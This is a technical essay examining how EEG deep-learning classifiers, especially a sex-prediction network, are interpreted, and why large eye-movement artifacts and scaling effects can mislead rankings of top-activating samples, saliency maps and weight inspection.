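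The groups also differ in how extreme they are. At an accuracy of 85.1%, the network would misclassify about 73 of the 492 people in the validation set, or around 37 of each sex if the errors were split evenly. The top 20 would then be more than half of each misclassified group, but only about a tenth of each correctly classified group. The top tenths of the males and females are bound to differ more than typical males and females do.

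A difference that is constant across frequencies may also have a simple cause. EEG software usually plots power on a logarithmic scale, where amplifying the whole signal by a fixed factor raises the entire curve by the same amount. People with thinner skulls would show such a shift because more of the brain's voltage reaches the scalp. The misclassified groups may therefore differ mainly in overall signal strength, with smaller additional differences in theta and beta.

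Averaging the spectra dilutes a single strange epoch, much as summing the activations does. For example, suppose a drift multiplies the power at 1 Hz by 100 in one of a person's 80 epochs. The person's average power at 1 Hz is then

(79 × 1 + 1 × 100) / 80 ≈ 2.2

times its usual value. Averaged with 19 people who have no drifts, the figure falls to about 1.06, which would hardly be visible in a plot.

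The result is different if all 20 people have such drifts in 16 of their 80 epochs. Each person's average is then (64 × 1 + 16 × 100) / 80 = 20.8 times the usual value, and so is the group's average. Ranking people by their summed activation can produce such a group, because if drifts excite the female neuron, people who often have them will have high sums and end up in the top 20.

Averaging all 24 channels would make these people harder to recognize, because it hides whether the extra power is at the front of the head. The comparison of the misclassified groups also starts at 1 Hz. Drowsy eyes roll at 0.25–0.5 Hz, so a group of people with rolling eyes might not show a distinct peak.

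Comparing the two rankings would help show whether the drift was a stray event. It probably was if the participant with the drifting epoch had an otherwise unremarkable sum. If the same participant was also among the top 20 females, the next step would be to check how many of their other epochs contain drifts. Truong and colleagues don't report this participant's place in the second ranking.

### Synthetic inputs

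Truong and colleagues also used activation maximization on the convolutional filters and the two output neurons. The synthetic inputs for first-layer filters had smooth spectra in which power fell with frequency, as in real EEG. The inputs for deeper layers contained more theta and alpha activity.

Some filters in the fourth and fifth layers also responded in distinctive ways to frequencies above 25 Hz. Truong and colleagues suggest that the network might use these frequencies as a feature or as a sign of artifacts. But preprocessing had removed almost everything above 25 Hz from the data, so the network had very little to learn from in that range. The search for a synthetic input, however, can add any frequency up to 64 Hz, half the sampling rate. These filter responses may therefore be a by-product of training that plays no role in classifying real epochs.

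For the output neurons, they synthesized 20 male and 20 female epochs, each starting from a different set of random numbers. The male epochs had a clear peak at 7–8 Hz and the female ones didn't. Repeating the search shows that the peak doesn't depend on a particular starting point, but not that another network trained on the same data from different initial weights would produce the same peak.

These results don't explain the drift. If the female neuron responds to slow drifts, a synthetic epoch might contain one, but it would be hard to see in the published comparison, which focuses on spectral peaks, or in the scalp maps, which show power at 6 Hz.

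### Tracing activations back to the input

A third method, reverse convolution, starts from a real epoch and traces a filter's activation back to the voltages that caused it. It builds on the fact that a convolution is a multiplication by a matrix. If x is the input written as one long column of numbers, and W is the matrix that holds the filter's weights, the filter's output is

y = Wx.

The reverse step multiplies by the transposed matrix (W with rows and columns exchanged):

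z = Wᵀy.

The result z has the same shape as x but is not an exact copy of it. To trace one filter, the program sets all other activations in that filter's layer to zero, then works backwards through the layers, reversing each step. To reverse pooling, it puts each value back in the position the maximum came from. It also sets negative values to zero.

The result depends on which epoch the researcher puts in. Truong and colleagues write that they used the "best" samples from the ranking because these were more likely to contain features unique to a class. This choice could carry an artifact from one explanation to the next. If the drifting epoch goes into the reverse convolution, the reconstructed pattern will probably contain the drift too. A reader might then think the second method confirms the first, although both results come from the same two seconds of EEG.

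It isn't certain that this happened. The caption of the corresponding figure refers to ten randomly selected samples, which would avoid the problem unless they were drawn from the best ones. The spectra in the figure have fairly similar weight on all frequencies, and very few of the 100 filters in the last convolutional layer were active.

Reverse convolution works only for convolutional layers, so Truong and colleagues used saliency maps for the two output neurons. A saliency map gives every voltage in the epoch a score:

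s = |∂a/∂x|.

Each voltage's score is the size of the change in the neuron's activation a when the voltage x changes slightly. The researchers masked the 30% of voltages with the lowest scores, replacing them with straight lines between the remaining points, and compared the spectra before and after. In many epochs, theta and alpha were more prominent after masking. Part of this may come from the masking itself, because straight lines smooth the signal and remove fast activity more than slow activity.

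They also found that the maps for the male and female neurons always emphasized the same frequencies, and concluded that the same frequencies inform both decisions. The agreement is less informative than it seems. The usual training objective for classification, cross-entropy, has these gradients for the two logits:

∂L/∂z₁ = p₁ − y₁ and ∂L/∂z₂ = −(p₁ − y₁),

where L is the training error, p₁ is the predicted probability of class 1, and y₁ is 1 for epochs of class 1 and 0 for all others. Whatever pushes one logit up pushes the other down by the same amount. The two neurons therefore tend to acquire weights that are close to mirror images, and since a saliency map ignores the sign, their maps should look similar in almost any network with two classes.

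### The conclusion about theta

As a last check, Truong and colleagues compared the spectra of all male and all female epochs in the validation set. The sexes differed at 5–8 Hz and in the alpha band. This comparison didn't use the network or rank the epochs, so it wasn't limited to a few extreme ones. It shows a difference that a network could use, but not whether this network uses it.

They concluded that the network relies mostly on theta. Correctly classified males and females differed most in alpha, but they argue that these people were easy to classify anyway because the sexes differed in every band. Among the misclassified people, theta stood out more. The difference at 20–23 Hz also stood out, but they don't discuss it. It lies in the range that van Putten, Olbrich and Arns (2018), in *Predicting sex from brain rhythms with deep learning*, had identified as their own network's main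 distinguishing feature.

The averages over people, the synthetic inputs and the comparison of all epochs point to frequencies around 5–8 Hz, so the argument for theta doesn't depend on the drifting epoch. Other research makes a sex difference at these frequencies plausible. *Spontaneous cortical MEG activity undergoes unique age- and sex-related changes* reports, from magnetic recordings of brain activity, that theta power falls with age in boys and rises in girls as they approach adolescence. *Comparison of comprehensive quantitative EEG metrics between typically developing boys and girls* found less spectral power in girls than in boys at rest, whereas studies of young adults had found the opposite. Any such difference may therefore depend heavily on age.

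Age also affects whether "theta" is the right name for the 7–8 Hz peak. The alpha rhythm is slower in children. Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues give its normal range as 6.9–10.5 Hz at ages 6–7 and 7.7–11.3 Hz at ages 8–15. In a group with a mean age of 10.5, a peak at 7–8 Hz could be a slow alpha rhythm.

Eye movements could also contribute. *Physiological artifacts in scalp EEG and ear-EEG* reports that sideways eye movements mainly affected frontal electrodes in the theta and alpha bands, the same two bands in which the sexes differed. Drowsiness both increases the brain's theta activity and makes the eyes roll slowly. *State Changes During Resting-State (Magneto)encephalographic Studies* used these signs to identify drowsy periods in eyes-closed recordings. If one sex became drowsy more often during the session, the network could have learned both a theta difference and an eye-movement difference,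 neither of which would be a lasting difference between male and female brains.

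## Why high-amplitude artifacts rank so high

A large artifact can reach the top of an activation ranking even when it is unrelated to the class, because networks like the sex classifier tend to give larger outputs for larger inputs. A ranking also selects extremes, so a small group of epochs with widely scattered logits can fill the top places even if their average logit is ordinary.

### Larger voltages give larger logits

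A layer usually adds a constant, the bias, to each of its weighted sums. Without biases, multiplying every voltage in an epoch by the same positive number a has a simple effect, because each step passes the factor on:

- Convolutional and fully connected layers: W(ax) = a(Wx).
- ReLU, the step that sets negative values to zero: max(0, at) = a × max(0, t).
- Max pooling: max(at₁, at₂) = a × max(t₁, t₂).

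The whole network f therefore satisfies

f(ax) = a f(x) for a > 0.

Doubling the voltages doubles the logits, so logits of 2 and 0.5 become 4 and 1, and the difference between them doubles too. A negative logit becomes more negative, so scaling up an epoch raises its rank only if its logit was already positive.

The sex classifier consists of these steps plus biases. It also uses dropout, which switches off random units only during training. *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Applied to Electroencephalography* describes subtracting each channel's mean from each epoch, which removes a constant offset but not a drift. The paper reports no rescaling of the voltages, so a large drift entered the network at full size.

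Because of biases, a logit is only approximately proportional to the size of the input. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) splits each logit of a ReLU network into a part that scales with the input and a remainder that comes from the biases and stays constant as long as the same units are active. For example, a logit of 3 might have a scaling part of 2 and a remainder of 1. If the epoch becomes ten times as large and the same units stay active, the logit rises to 21 (10 × 2 + 1) instead of 30. Biases matter less as the input grows. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows that in networks with random weights, biases have little influence on which units are active when the input is large.

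An artifact doesn't multiply an epoch, however. It adds a new pattern to it. As long as the same units are active, the contributions of the two patterns to the logit also add up. With invented numbers, where the weight is the network's overall response per microvolt:

| Pattern | Size | Weight | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain pattern | 20 µV | 0.10 | 2 |
| Drift | 200 µV | 0.02 | 4 |

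The epoch's logit is 6, and two thirds of it comes from the drift, although the network is five times as sensitive to the brain pattern. If the drift's weight were −0.02, the logit would be −2 and the epoch would fall towards the bottom of the ranking. If the weight were zero, the drift would have no effect, however large it was.

Training should discourage a useless weight of 0.02 if it affects only one of the two logits. Adding 4 to one logit can move a probability from 0.5 to 0.98, which sharply increases the loss when the prediction is wrong. But if both output neurons have the same weight, it doesn't affect the loss, because adding the same amount to both logits leaves the softmax output unchanged. Training therefore does little to remove it.

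### Theory on inputs far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved a related result for networks with biases. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant. If an input keeps growing in a fixed direction, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have the same rate, the gap between the leading class and the others grows without limit, and the leading class's probability approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting input.

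They also measured how much scaling this takes in practice by multiplying images of random noise by increasing factors until a trained network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 and 9.9 for two networks trained on small photographs, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Training the networks to be unsure about noise raised the median for one of the photograph networks from 8.1 to 45.3 but left the other at 9.9.

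A blink is around ten times as large as the underlying EEG, which is within the range of these factors. But the comparison is loose, because an artifact changes an epoch's shape as well as its size. The theorem also concerns probabilities, so it guarantees only that one class's logit increases relative to the others. That logit need not be large and positive, because the others could fall faster.

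Later work on overconfidence also mostly changes the probability. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) treats the weights as uncertain, which lowers the confidence far from the data. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) points out that such networks can still be overconfident, and proposes a model whose uncertainty grows faster with distance from the data. Neither method stops the average logit from growing, so a ranking by logit could still put a large artifact first.

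*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite tendency. When image and text networks were tested on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits and noisy photographs, their outputs moved towards a constant close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. The paper attributes this to trained weights responding mainly to a few patterns. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output.

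The two results are compatible because an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily a large one. Kang and colleagues' theory assumes that input size has an upper limit, so it doesn't cover an input that keeps growing. They also report exceptions. When they added isolated extreme pixels to photographs of faces, the signal inside an age-estimating network grew, and the network predicted higher ages. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Similarly, a slow drift might match a filter that learned to detect slow brain waves.

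An EEG network's training data may include artifacts. The group left all contaminated epochs in the sex classifier's training set, so training could have shaped the network's response to them. Neither theory predicts what that response will be.

### A few scattered epochs can fill the top

Selecting the top-activating samples can favour artifacts even when artifacts have no average effect on the logit. Suppose a dataset has 71,300 epochs, as the sex classifier's training set does, and 1% of them (713) contain artifacts. In this example, the clean epochs' logits follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The artifact epochs' logits also have mean 0, but their standard deviation is 3. Neither set of logits depends on the person's true class.

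| Logit above | Clean epochs expected | Artifact epochs expected | Share with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,294 | 357 | 1% |
| 2 | 1,606 | 180 | 10% |
| 3 | 95 | 113 | 54% |
| 4 | 2 | 65 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 34 | over 99.9% |

Artifacts make up 1% of the dataset but 97% of the epochs with a logit above 4, because their density falls much more slowly than that of clean epochs as the logit increases. At a logit t, the density of clean epochs is proportional to exp(−t²/2), and that of artifact epochs to exp(−t²/18).

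The large voltages of artifacts could explain the wider spread of activations. Drifts differ in direction, shape and timing, so a network may respond positively to some and negatively to others. If the brain signal contributes a standard deviation of 1 and the artifact independently contributes 2.8, the total standard deviation is √(1² + 2.8²) ≈ 3. For drifts of 200 µV, the artifact contributes 2.8 if the network's response per microvolt has a standard deviation of only 0.014 across drifts.

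Artifacts can still make up most of the epochs above 4 when their spread is smaller or they are rarer. If the standard deviation of the artifact epochs were 2 instead of 3, their share would be 88%, and at 1.5 it would be 55%. If the standard deviation stayed at 3 but only 0.1% of all epochs had artifacts, the share would be 74%.

The assumption that clean logits centre on zero matters more. A working classifier gives the two classes different logits. Suppose the clean epochs of one class average 2 and those of the other −2, each with a standard deviation of 1, while the artifact epochs stay as before. About 803 clean epochs and 65 artifact epochs then exceed a logit of 4, so artifacts make up only 7% of the epochs above that level. Above 6, about 1 clean epoch and 16 artifact epochs remain, so artifacts make up 94%. The top ten epochs would therefore be almost all artifacts, even though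 most of the top 800 would be clean EEG.

Real logits may not follow normal distributions. If clean epochs produce extreme logits more often than they would under a normal distribution, artifacts will make up a smaller share of the top samples. Epochs from the same person also resemble one another, which makes the actual counts vary more without changing the expected counts. A single restless participant could therefore supply most of the top samples.

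### Comparing the rankings of both classes

Comparing the two classes' rankings is a quick first test of why an artifact ranks high. An artifact that ranks high only because it is large or because it scatters the logits should rank high for both classes. In the first example above, about 65 artifact epochs also have logits below −4. If the other neuron's logit is the negative of the first's, these epochs lead the other class's ranking. An artifact that specifically raises one class's logit should top only that class's ranking.

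| Effect of the artifact | Top of class 1 by logit | Top of class 2 by logit | Top by difference between logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises both logits equally | Artifacts | Artifacts, often the same epochs | No advantage for artifacts |
| Scatters the logits in opposite directions | Artifacts | Artifacts, but different epochs | Artifacts for both classes |
| Raises only the logit of class 1 | Artifacts | Few artifacts | Artifacts for class 1 |
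| Lowers both logits equally | Few artifacts | Few artifacts | No advantage for artifacts |

The same epochs can top both lists only if the researcher ranks all epochs for both neurons. Truong and colleagues restricted each list to epochs that the network assigned to that neuron's class, so no epoch could appear in both.

The comparison should count artifacts by kind, regardless of polarity. Because the two output neurons tend to be near mirror images, one may respond to leftward eye movements and the other to rightward ones. Someone who searched the second list only for the exact waveform from the first would wrongly conclude that the artifact was specific to one class.

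A network could also use overall signal size to tell girls from boys. *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Applied to Electroencephalography* notes that girls generally have thinner skulls than boys of the same age, which would make their EEG stronger. If a network learned from this to associate large voltages with girls, any large artifact could raise the female logit. Artifacts would then top only the female ranking, even if boys and girls produced equally many.

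Misclassified epochs help with this case. If drifts are equally common in both sexes and push epochs towards "female" equally strongly in both, they should also appear near the top of the list of boys' epochs classified as female. If drifts are rare there, they may be more common in girls, or girls' drifts may differ from boys'.

The published results don't show which pattern applies to the sex classifier. Truong and colleagues mention implausible top samples for both sexes, so artifacts may have topped both rankings, but the paper shows only the female example.

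### Standardizing each epoch

The scaling argument depends on the network receiving the original voltages. Many researchers standardize each epoch first, and dividing by its standard deviation removes differences in overall amplitude between epochs.

Standardization also lets a large artifact shrink the brain signal beside it. An epoch is the sum of a brain signal and an artifact, and if the two are uncorrelated, its standard deviation is

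s = √(s_brain² + s_artifact²).

Standardization divides both parts by s. If the brain signal and the drift in the earlier example have standard deviations of 20 and 200 µV, s is about 201 µV. After standardization, the brain signal has a standard deviation of about 0.1 in the contaminated epoch, compared with 1 in a clean epoch, while the drift has a standard deviation of almost 1.

If the network's relative sensitivities stay the same, a brain signal of size 1 contributes 2 to the logit and a drift of size 1 contributes 0.4. The clean epoch then has a logit of 2, and the contaminated epoch has a logit of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Without standardization, the contaminated epoch ranked first, with a logit of 6 compared with 2 for the clean epoch. For it to rank first again, the network's sensitivity to the drift would have to be about 1.8, nearly as high as its sensitivity to the brain pattern. A network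 trained on standardized epochs could learn such a sensitivity, so standardization removes the advantage of size but doesn't guarantee a ranking free of artifacts.

The effect of an artifact depends on how the data are scaled. *Time-space-frequency feature Fusion for 3-channel motor imagery classification* (2023) divides each trial by its largest absolute voltage, so a single brief spike shrinks the rest of the trial. Robust scaling instead uses the median and the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A blink that fills 15% of an epoch barely changes this range, so both the brain signal and the blink keep their size. A drift that rises steadily from −100 to 100 µV has an interquartile range of 100 µV, compared with about 13 µV for clean EEG with a standard deviation of 10 µV, so robust scaling would shrink the brain signal about sevenfold.

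Scaling can use one factor for the whole epoch or one for each channel. With a single factor, a drift at the forehead also shrinks the alpha rhythm at the back of the head. Separate factors avoid this in channels that the drift doesn't reach, but they discard the amplitude differences between channels, which help identify an eye movement.

In *Data Normalization Strategies for EEG Deep Learning*, Truong and Delorme (2025) compared such choices on resting EEG from 2,836 participants in the Healthy Brain Network. They used robust scaling because some recordings contained extremely large voltages. For each option, they trained a sex classifier from five different starting points and tested it on people outside the training set.

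| Scaling of each two-second epoch | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One factor for all channels | 62% |
| A separate factor for each channel | 83% |

Scaling each channel over the whole recording, without also scaling each epoch, gave only 48%. This scaling leaves a contaminated epoch just as large relative to the same person's other epochs. The failures are probably due to training difficulties rather than a lack of information, since the 2021 network reached 80.6% on unscaled voltages.

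The 83% accuracy shows that a network can predict sex without information about how large the voltages are. The 2021 network had access to this information, so it may still have used it. Truong and Delorme measured accuracy and didn't examine the top-activating samples, so their results don't show whether scaling removed artifacts from the top of the ranking.

### Limits inside and outside the network

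Clipping sets every voltage beyond a chosen limit to that limit. With a limit of 100 µV, the drift in the example would contribute 2 to the logit instead of 4. But while a channel is at the limit, its voltage is flat, so the brain signal in that stretch is lost.

Some networks use activation functions that level off, such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose output lies between −1 and 1. If the last hidden layer uses this function, no logit can exceed the sum of the absolute values of the output neuron's weights, plus its bias. Beyond a certain size, a larger artifact hardly changes the output. But an artifact that drives many units to their limits at once can still bring the logit close to its maximum.

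In a trained network, batch normalization leaves an unusually large epoch unusually large. During training, it rescales each unit's values using the mean and standard deviation of a batch of examples. *Batch Normalization* (2015) explains that these statistics are fixed once training ends, so it then applies the same linear transformation to every input.

Layer normalization calculates the mean and standard deviation across the units of a layer, separately for each example. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) shows that multiplying a single example by a constant leaves the output unchanged, because the constant also multiplies the standard deviation and cancels out. This is exact only if no biases come before the normalization. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) describes a simpler version that doesn't subtract the mean but keeps this property. Both versions have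 the same trade-off as standardizing an epoch. If an artifact dominates the layer's values, dividing by their overall size shrinks the contribution of the brain signal.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer normalization anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network limits the network's average output for every input. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. Small networks trained on simple curves behaved similarly, as those without layer normalization continued the curve in a straight line beyond the data, while those with it levelled off. The guarantee depends on how training proceeds, because a network with layer normalization can fit the training data perfectly with weights that give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere.

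A transformer typically passes a running sum of values from block to block, and each block normalizes only its own copy before adding its result. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, show that a large input can therefore pass through the running sum at full size. However, a final normalization just before the output limits how large the output can get. In their experiments on fitting polynomials, the predictions of transformers with this final step stopped at fixed values as the inputs grew. In an EEG transformer, several large artifacts could end up close to such a limit, and their ranking would then depend on small differences.

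### Measurements in EEG networks

The scaling rule and the expected counts follow mathematically from their assumptions, but how well a particular EEG network fits those assumptions has to be measured. Cao and colleagues' editing experiment provides some evidence that size matters in EEG models, since removing the alpha band changed the voltages 3.4 to 8.3 times as much as the control edit, depending on the dataset. However, they measured responses to edits, not which real epochs ranked highest.

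Multiplying clean epochs by factors such as 0.5, 2 and 5 and plotting the logits against the factor would test scaling directly. A nearly straight line would mean that the network follows the scaling rule, whereas a curve that levels off would suggest that some part of the network limits the response. Adding real drifts of different sizes to clean epochs would show how strongly the network responds to the drifts themselves.

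To measure the spread, researchers need to label the artifacts, for instance using the EOG. They can then compare the mean and standard deviation of the logits in clean and contaminated epochs, separately for each true class. If contaminated epochs have the same mean but a larger spread, the spread alone can put them at the top of the ranking. If their mean is shifted towards one class, the network responds to the artifact in a class-specific way.

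## What an artifact in a top-activating sample does and does not show

Someone who sees the drifting epoch at the top of the female ranking may reason as follows:

1. This epoch excites the female neuron more than any other.
2. It visibly contains an eye movement.
3. So eye movements excite the female neuron.
4. So the classifier uses eye movements to tell the sexes apart.

The first two statements are observations and the other two are inferences. The observations show that the dataset still contained large drifts after preprocessing, and that the network could give its highest female output to an epoch containing a drift. They don't show what caused that output.

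### Where the reasoning can fail

The top-ranked epoch has the highest logit only among the epochs the researcher searched. Truong and colleagues found the drifting epoch among correctly classified girls, so a boy's epoch misclassified as a girl's could have had a higher logit. Another dataset or training run might also put a different epoch first. If the top three logits are 12.1, 12.0 and 11.9, their order is nearly arbitrary, whereas a drop from 12 to 7 between the first and second needs an explanation.

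The claim that a sample contains an eye movement needs support from an EOG or a scalp map. Even a confirmed eye movement is only one part of the two-second epoch, which may also contain strong theta activity that the drift makes harder to see.

The step to the third statement assumes that the drift caused the high logit. The drift's actual effect is the difference

Δ = a(θ, x) − a(θ, x′),

where x is the recorded epoch and x′ is the same epoch without the drift. If the epoch has a logit of 6, it might have had a logit of 1, 6 or 8 without the drift. The drift would then have raised the logit by 5, left it unchanged or lowered it by 2. The ranking looks the same in all three cases. Nobody recorded x′, so researchers have to construct it by removing the artifact.

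A Δ of 5 for this drift would not establish the third statement, which is about eye movements in general. An eye movement in the opposite direction produces a drift of the opposite sign, which might lower the logit.

The last step fails if the drift raises both logits equally, because the decision depends only on their difference. If the drift changes that difference, it influences the decision, but it helps the network tell boys from girls only if their eye movements differ. If boys and girls make the same movements equally often, the network's response to those movements only adds errors. Gaze does predict the label in some EEG datasets, so researchers have to check whether it does in each one.

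### Four roles an artifact can play

| Role | Does the artifact predict the label? | Does it change the logit? | How common is it among the top samples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Yes | Yes, in favour of one class | More common than elsewhere for that class |
| Excitation without class information | No | Yes | Often more common than elsewhere, for one or both classes |
| Bystander | Possibly | No | As common as elsewhere, unless it accompanies the real cause |
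| Subtraction | Not by itself | Only if the subtraction is imperfect | Depends on what the subtraction leaves behind |

An artifact can be very common among the top-activating samples without affecting the network's output. For example, if theta activity raises the female logit and drowsiness produces both theta activity and rolling eye movements, most of the top epochs may contain eye movements that have no effect on the logit.

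Testing whether eye movements predict the label helps, but a network could use eye movements even if they don't predict the label by themselves. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example of two features that are uninformative separately but informative together. In EEG, the direction of gaze and the side with the stronger alpha rhythm might each be unrelated to the class, but whether they are on the same side might predict it.

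Another tempting check is a map that marks the parts of the epoch that most affected the network's output. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested such maps on networks trained to tell cats from dogs. They used three versions of the same pictures, 4,800 of each animal. In the first version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did.

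The networks trained on the first version had learned the watermark as a shortcut. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures in which the watermark was equally common in both animals. Yet five mapping methods highlighted the watermark in all the networks, including those that had never seen one in training. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the maps assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had been linked to one of the animals in training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that these maps respond mainly to conspicuous structures. A large drift is one of the most conspicuous structures in an EEG epoch, so a map that highlights it is weak evidence that the classifier uses it as a shortcut.

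Some maps are unreliable for EEG in more basic ways. *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compared seven mapping methods on three EEG datasets by deleting parts of the input and observing how the output changed. Three of the methods, including the saliency maps that Truong and colleagues used, mostly did no better than random maps. The other four did better on average but failed for some epochs. In one case, a map marked the electrode CP3 as the most important for the predicted class, but deleting that channel raised the class's probability from 0.6 to 0.98.

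### Subtracting eye activity

A network can read an eye-sensitive channel in order to remove eye activity from another channel. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two channels:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

Here s is the brain signal that differs between the classes, and d is a disturbance unrelated to them. Their example of a disturbance is the heartbeat, but it could equally be an eye movement that reaches both channels. A linear classifier can recover the brain signal exactly by subtracting one channel from the other:

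ŝ = x₁ − x₂ = s.

The classifier's weights are w = (1, −1). If the brain signal is 10 µV and the eye movement is 100 µV, the channels read 110 and 100 µV and the output is 10. Both channels have equally large weights, although the second contains no information about the class. A signal like this, which is uninformative but helps clean up an informative one, is called a suppressor.

A suppressor can even have a larger weight than the informative channel. In another example from the paper, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and the second 0.04. The best linear combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

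Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish the weights, which they call a filter, from the pattern, which describes how strongly the extracted signal appears in each channel. For a classifier with one output, the pattern is

a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ),

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels. If s and d are uncorrelated and have variances σₛ² and σ_d², the two-channel example gives

Σₓw = (σₛ² + σ_d² − σ_d², σ_d² − σ_d²) = (σₛ², 0).

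Since ŝ = s, ŝ has variance σₛ². The pattern is therefore a = (1, 0), which correctly shows that the signal is present only in the first channel. Researchers still use this conversion. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings because raw weights may only be cancelling correlated noise.

The pattern formula is equivalent to dividing each channel's covariance with the output by the output's variance. If a third channel contained an eye signal that rose and fell with s, its entry in the pattern would therefore be nonzero even if the classifier gave it a weight of zero. A pattern correctly excludes an eye signal that the classifier subtracts, but it can wrongly suggest that the classifier uses an eye signal when it doesn't, so it is useful to look at both the weights and the pattern.

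The conversion applies to linear classifiers. A deep network has no single set of weights to convert, but the underlying problem remains. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that several popular explanation methods consistently assign importance to suppressors, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) also describes this problem.

In the two-channel example, the subtraction is perfect and eye movements have no effect on the output. An epoch with a large eye movement therefore has no advantage in the ranking. Real subtraction is imperfect because different eye movements reach the electrodes in different proportions. Suppose 20% of a blink's voltage at the forehead reaches the first channel, and the network has learned the weights (1, −0.2). Another eye movement measures 200 µV at the forehead, and 30% of it reaches the first channel.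 The output is then

s + 0.3 × 200 − 0.2 × 200 = s + 20.

If the brain signal is also around 20 µV, this epoch could rank near the top, although the network uses the forehead channel only to remove eye activity. Deleting the forehead channel would contaminate the output with eye activity, making it s + 60. If only 10% of the eye movement reached the first channel, the network would subtract too much, and the epoch would fall in the ranking.

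### How far top examples mislead in other networks

Researchers have studied the reliability of top-activating examples most closely in language and image models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model, using four text collections with 624,712 sentences in total.

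Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated a neuron followed different patterns in different datasets, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron they examined. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw only the Quora sentences would conclude that the neuron detects song titles.

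Another test measured how easily people see patterns. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from the top of a ranking or was chosen at random.

| Sets of ten sentences | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for 25 neurons | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for 33 random directions | 82% | 18% | 0% |
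| 29 random selections | 14% | 38% | 48% |

A random direction is a randomly weighted sum of all the neurons. The top sentences for such directions shared patterns as often as those for real neurons, so a coherent list doesn't show that a neuron has a specific role. The main reason is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so if one sentence about songs ranks high, others like it will too. At least one annotator also saw a pattern in just over half of the random selections of sentences.

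A few unusual sentences appeared in many lists. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences whose activations were on average furthest from all others took up 48% of the places in the top-ten lists. One question about song lyrics was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Unusual sentences don't fully explain the misleading patterns, which persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of sentences.

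These findings suggest two checks for EEG. One is to repeat the ranking on recordings from another laboratory or task. If epochs with eye movements rank highest only in closed-eyes recordings, their rank may reflect those recordings more than the neuron. The other is to rank the same epochs for other units and for random directions in the last hidden layer. An epoch that tops most of these lists is probably just unusual, so it is less informative about the female neuron than one that tops only that neuron's list.

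Another comparison is with an untrained copy of the network, where large artifacts may also rank highest even though the weights are random. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) cites a similar result for language models, in which explanations based on top examples scored about as well for models with random weights as for trained ones. If the same artifacts rank highest before and after training, their rank is little evidence of what the network learned.

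But top examples aren't always misleading. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied features in a language model, which are combinations of neurons that often respond to a single topic. They had another model write new texts resembling each feature's activating examples and checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 (6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (2%) to a fifth or fewer. When a text failed to activate a feature, blinded raters judged it indistinguishable from the feature's real examples 79% of the time, so poor imitation doesn't explain most failures. But the researchers had first excluded about four fifths of the sampled features, partly because many activated too rarely to test.

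The comparable test in EEG is to collect further epochs with the same kind of eye movement and see whether they also have high logits. Looking only at top samples cannot answer this. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that checking how many top inputs fit an explanation measures only

recall = (top inputs that fit the explanation) / (all top inputs).

Suppose 4,000 of a dataset's 40,000 epochs contain eye movements, including all of the top 20. The explanation "eye movements" then has a recall of 100%. But those 20 are only 0.5% of the epochs with eye movements, and the other 3,980 might have ordinary logits. An explanation that fits every epoch, such as "contains a voltage", would also have a recall of 100%.

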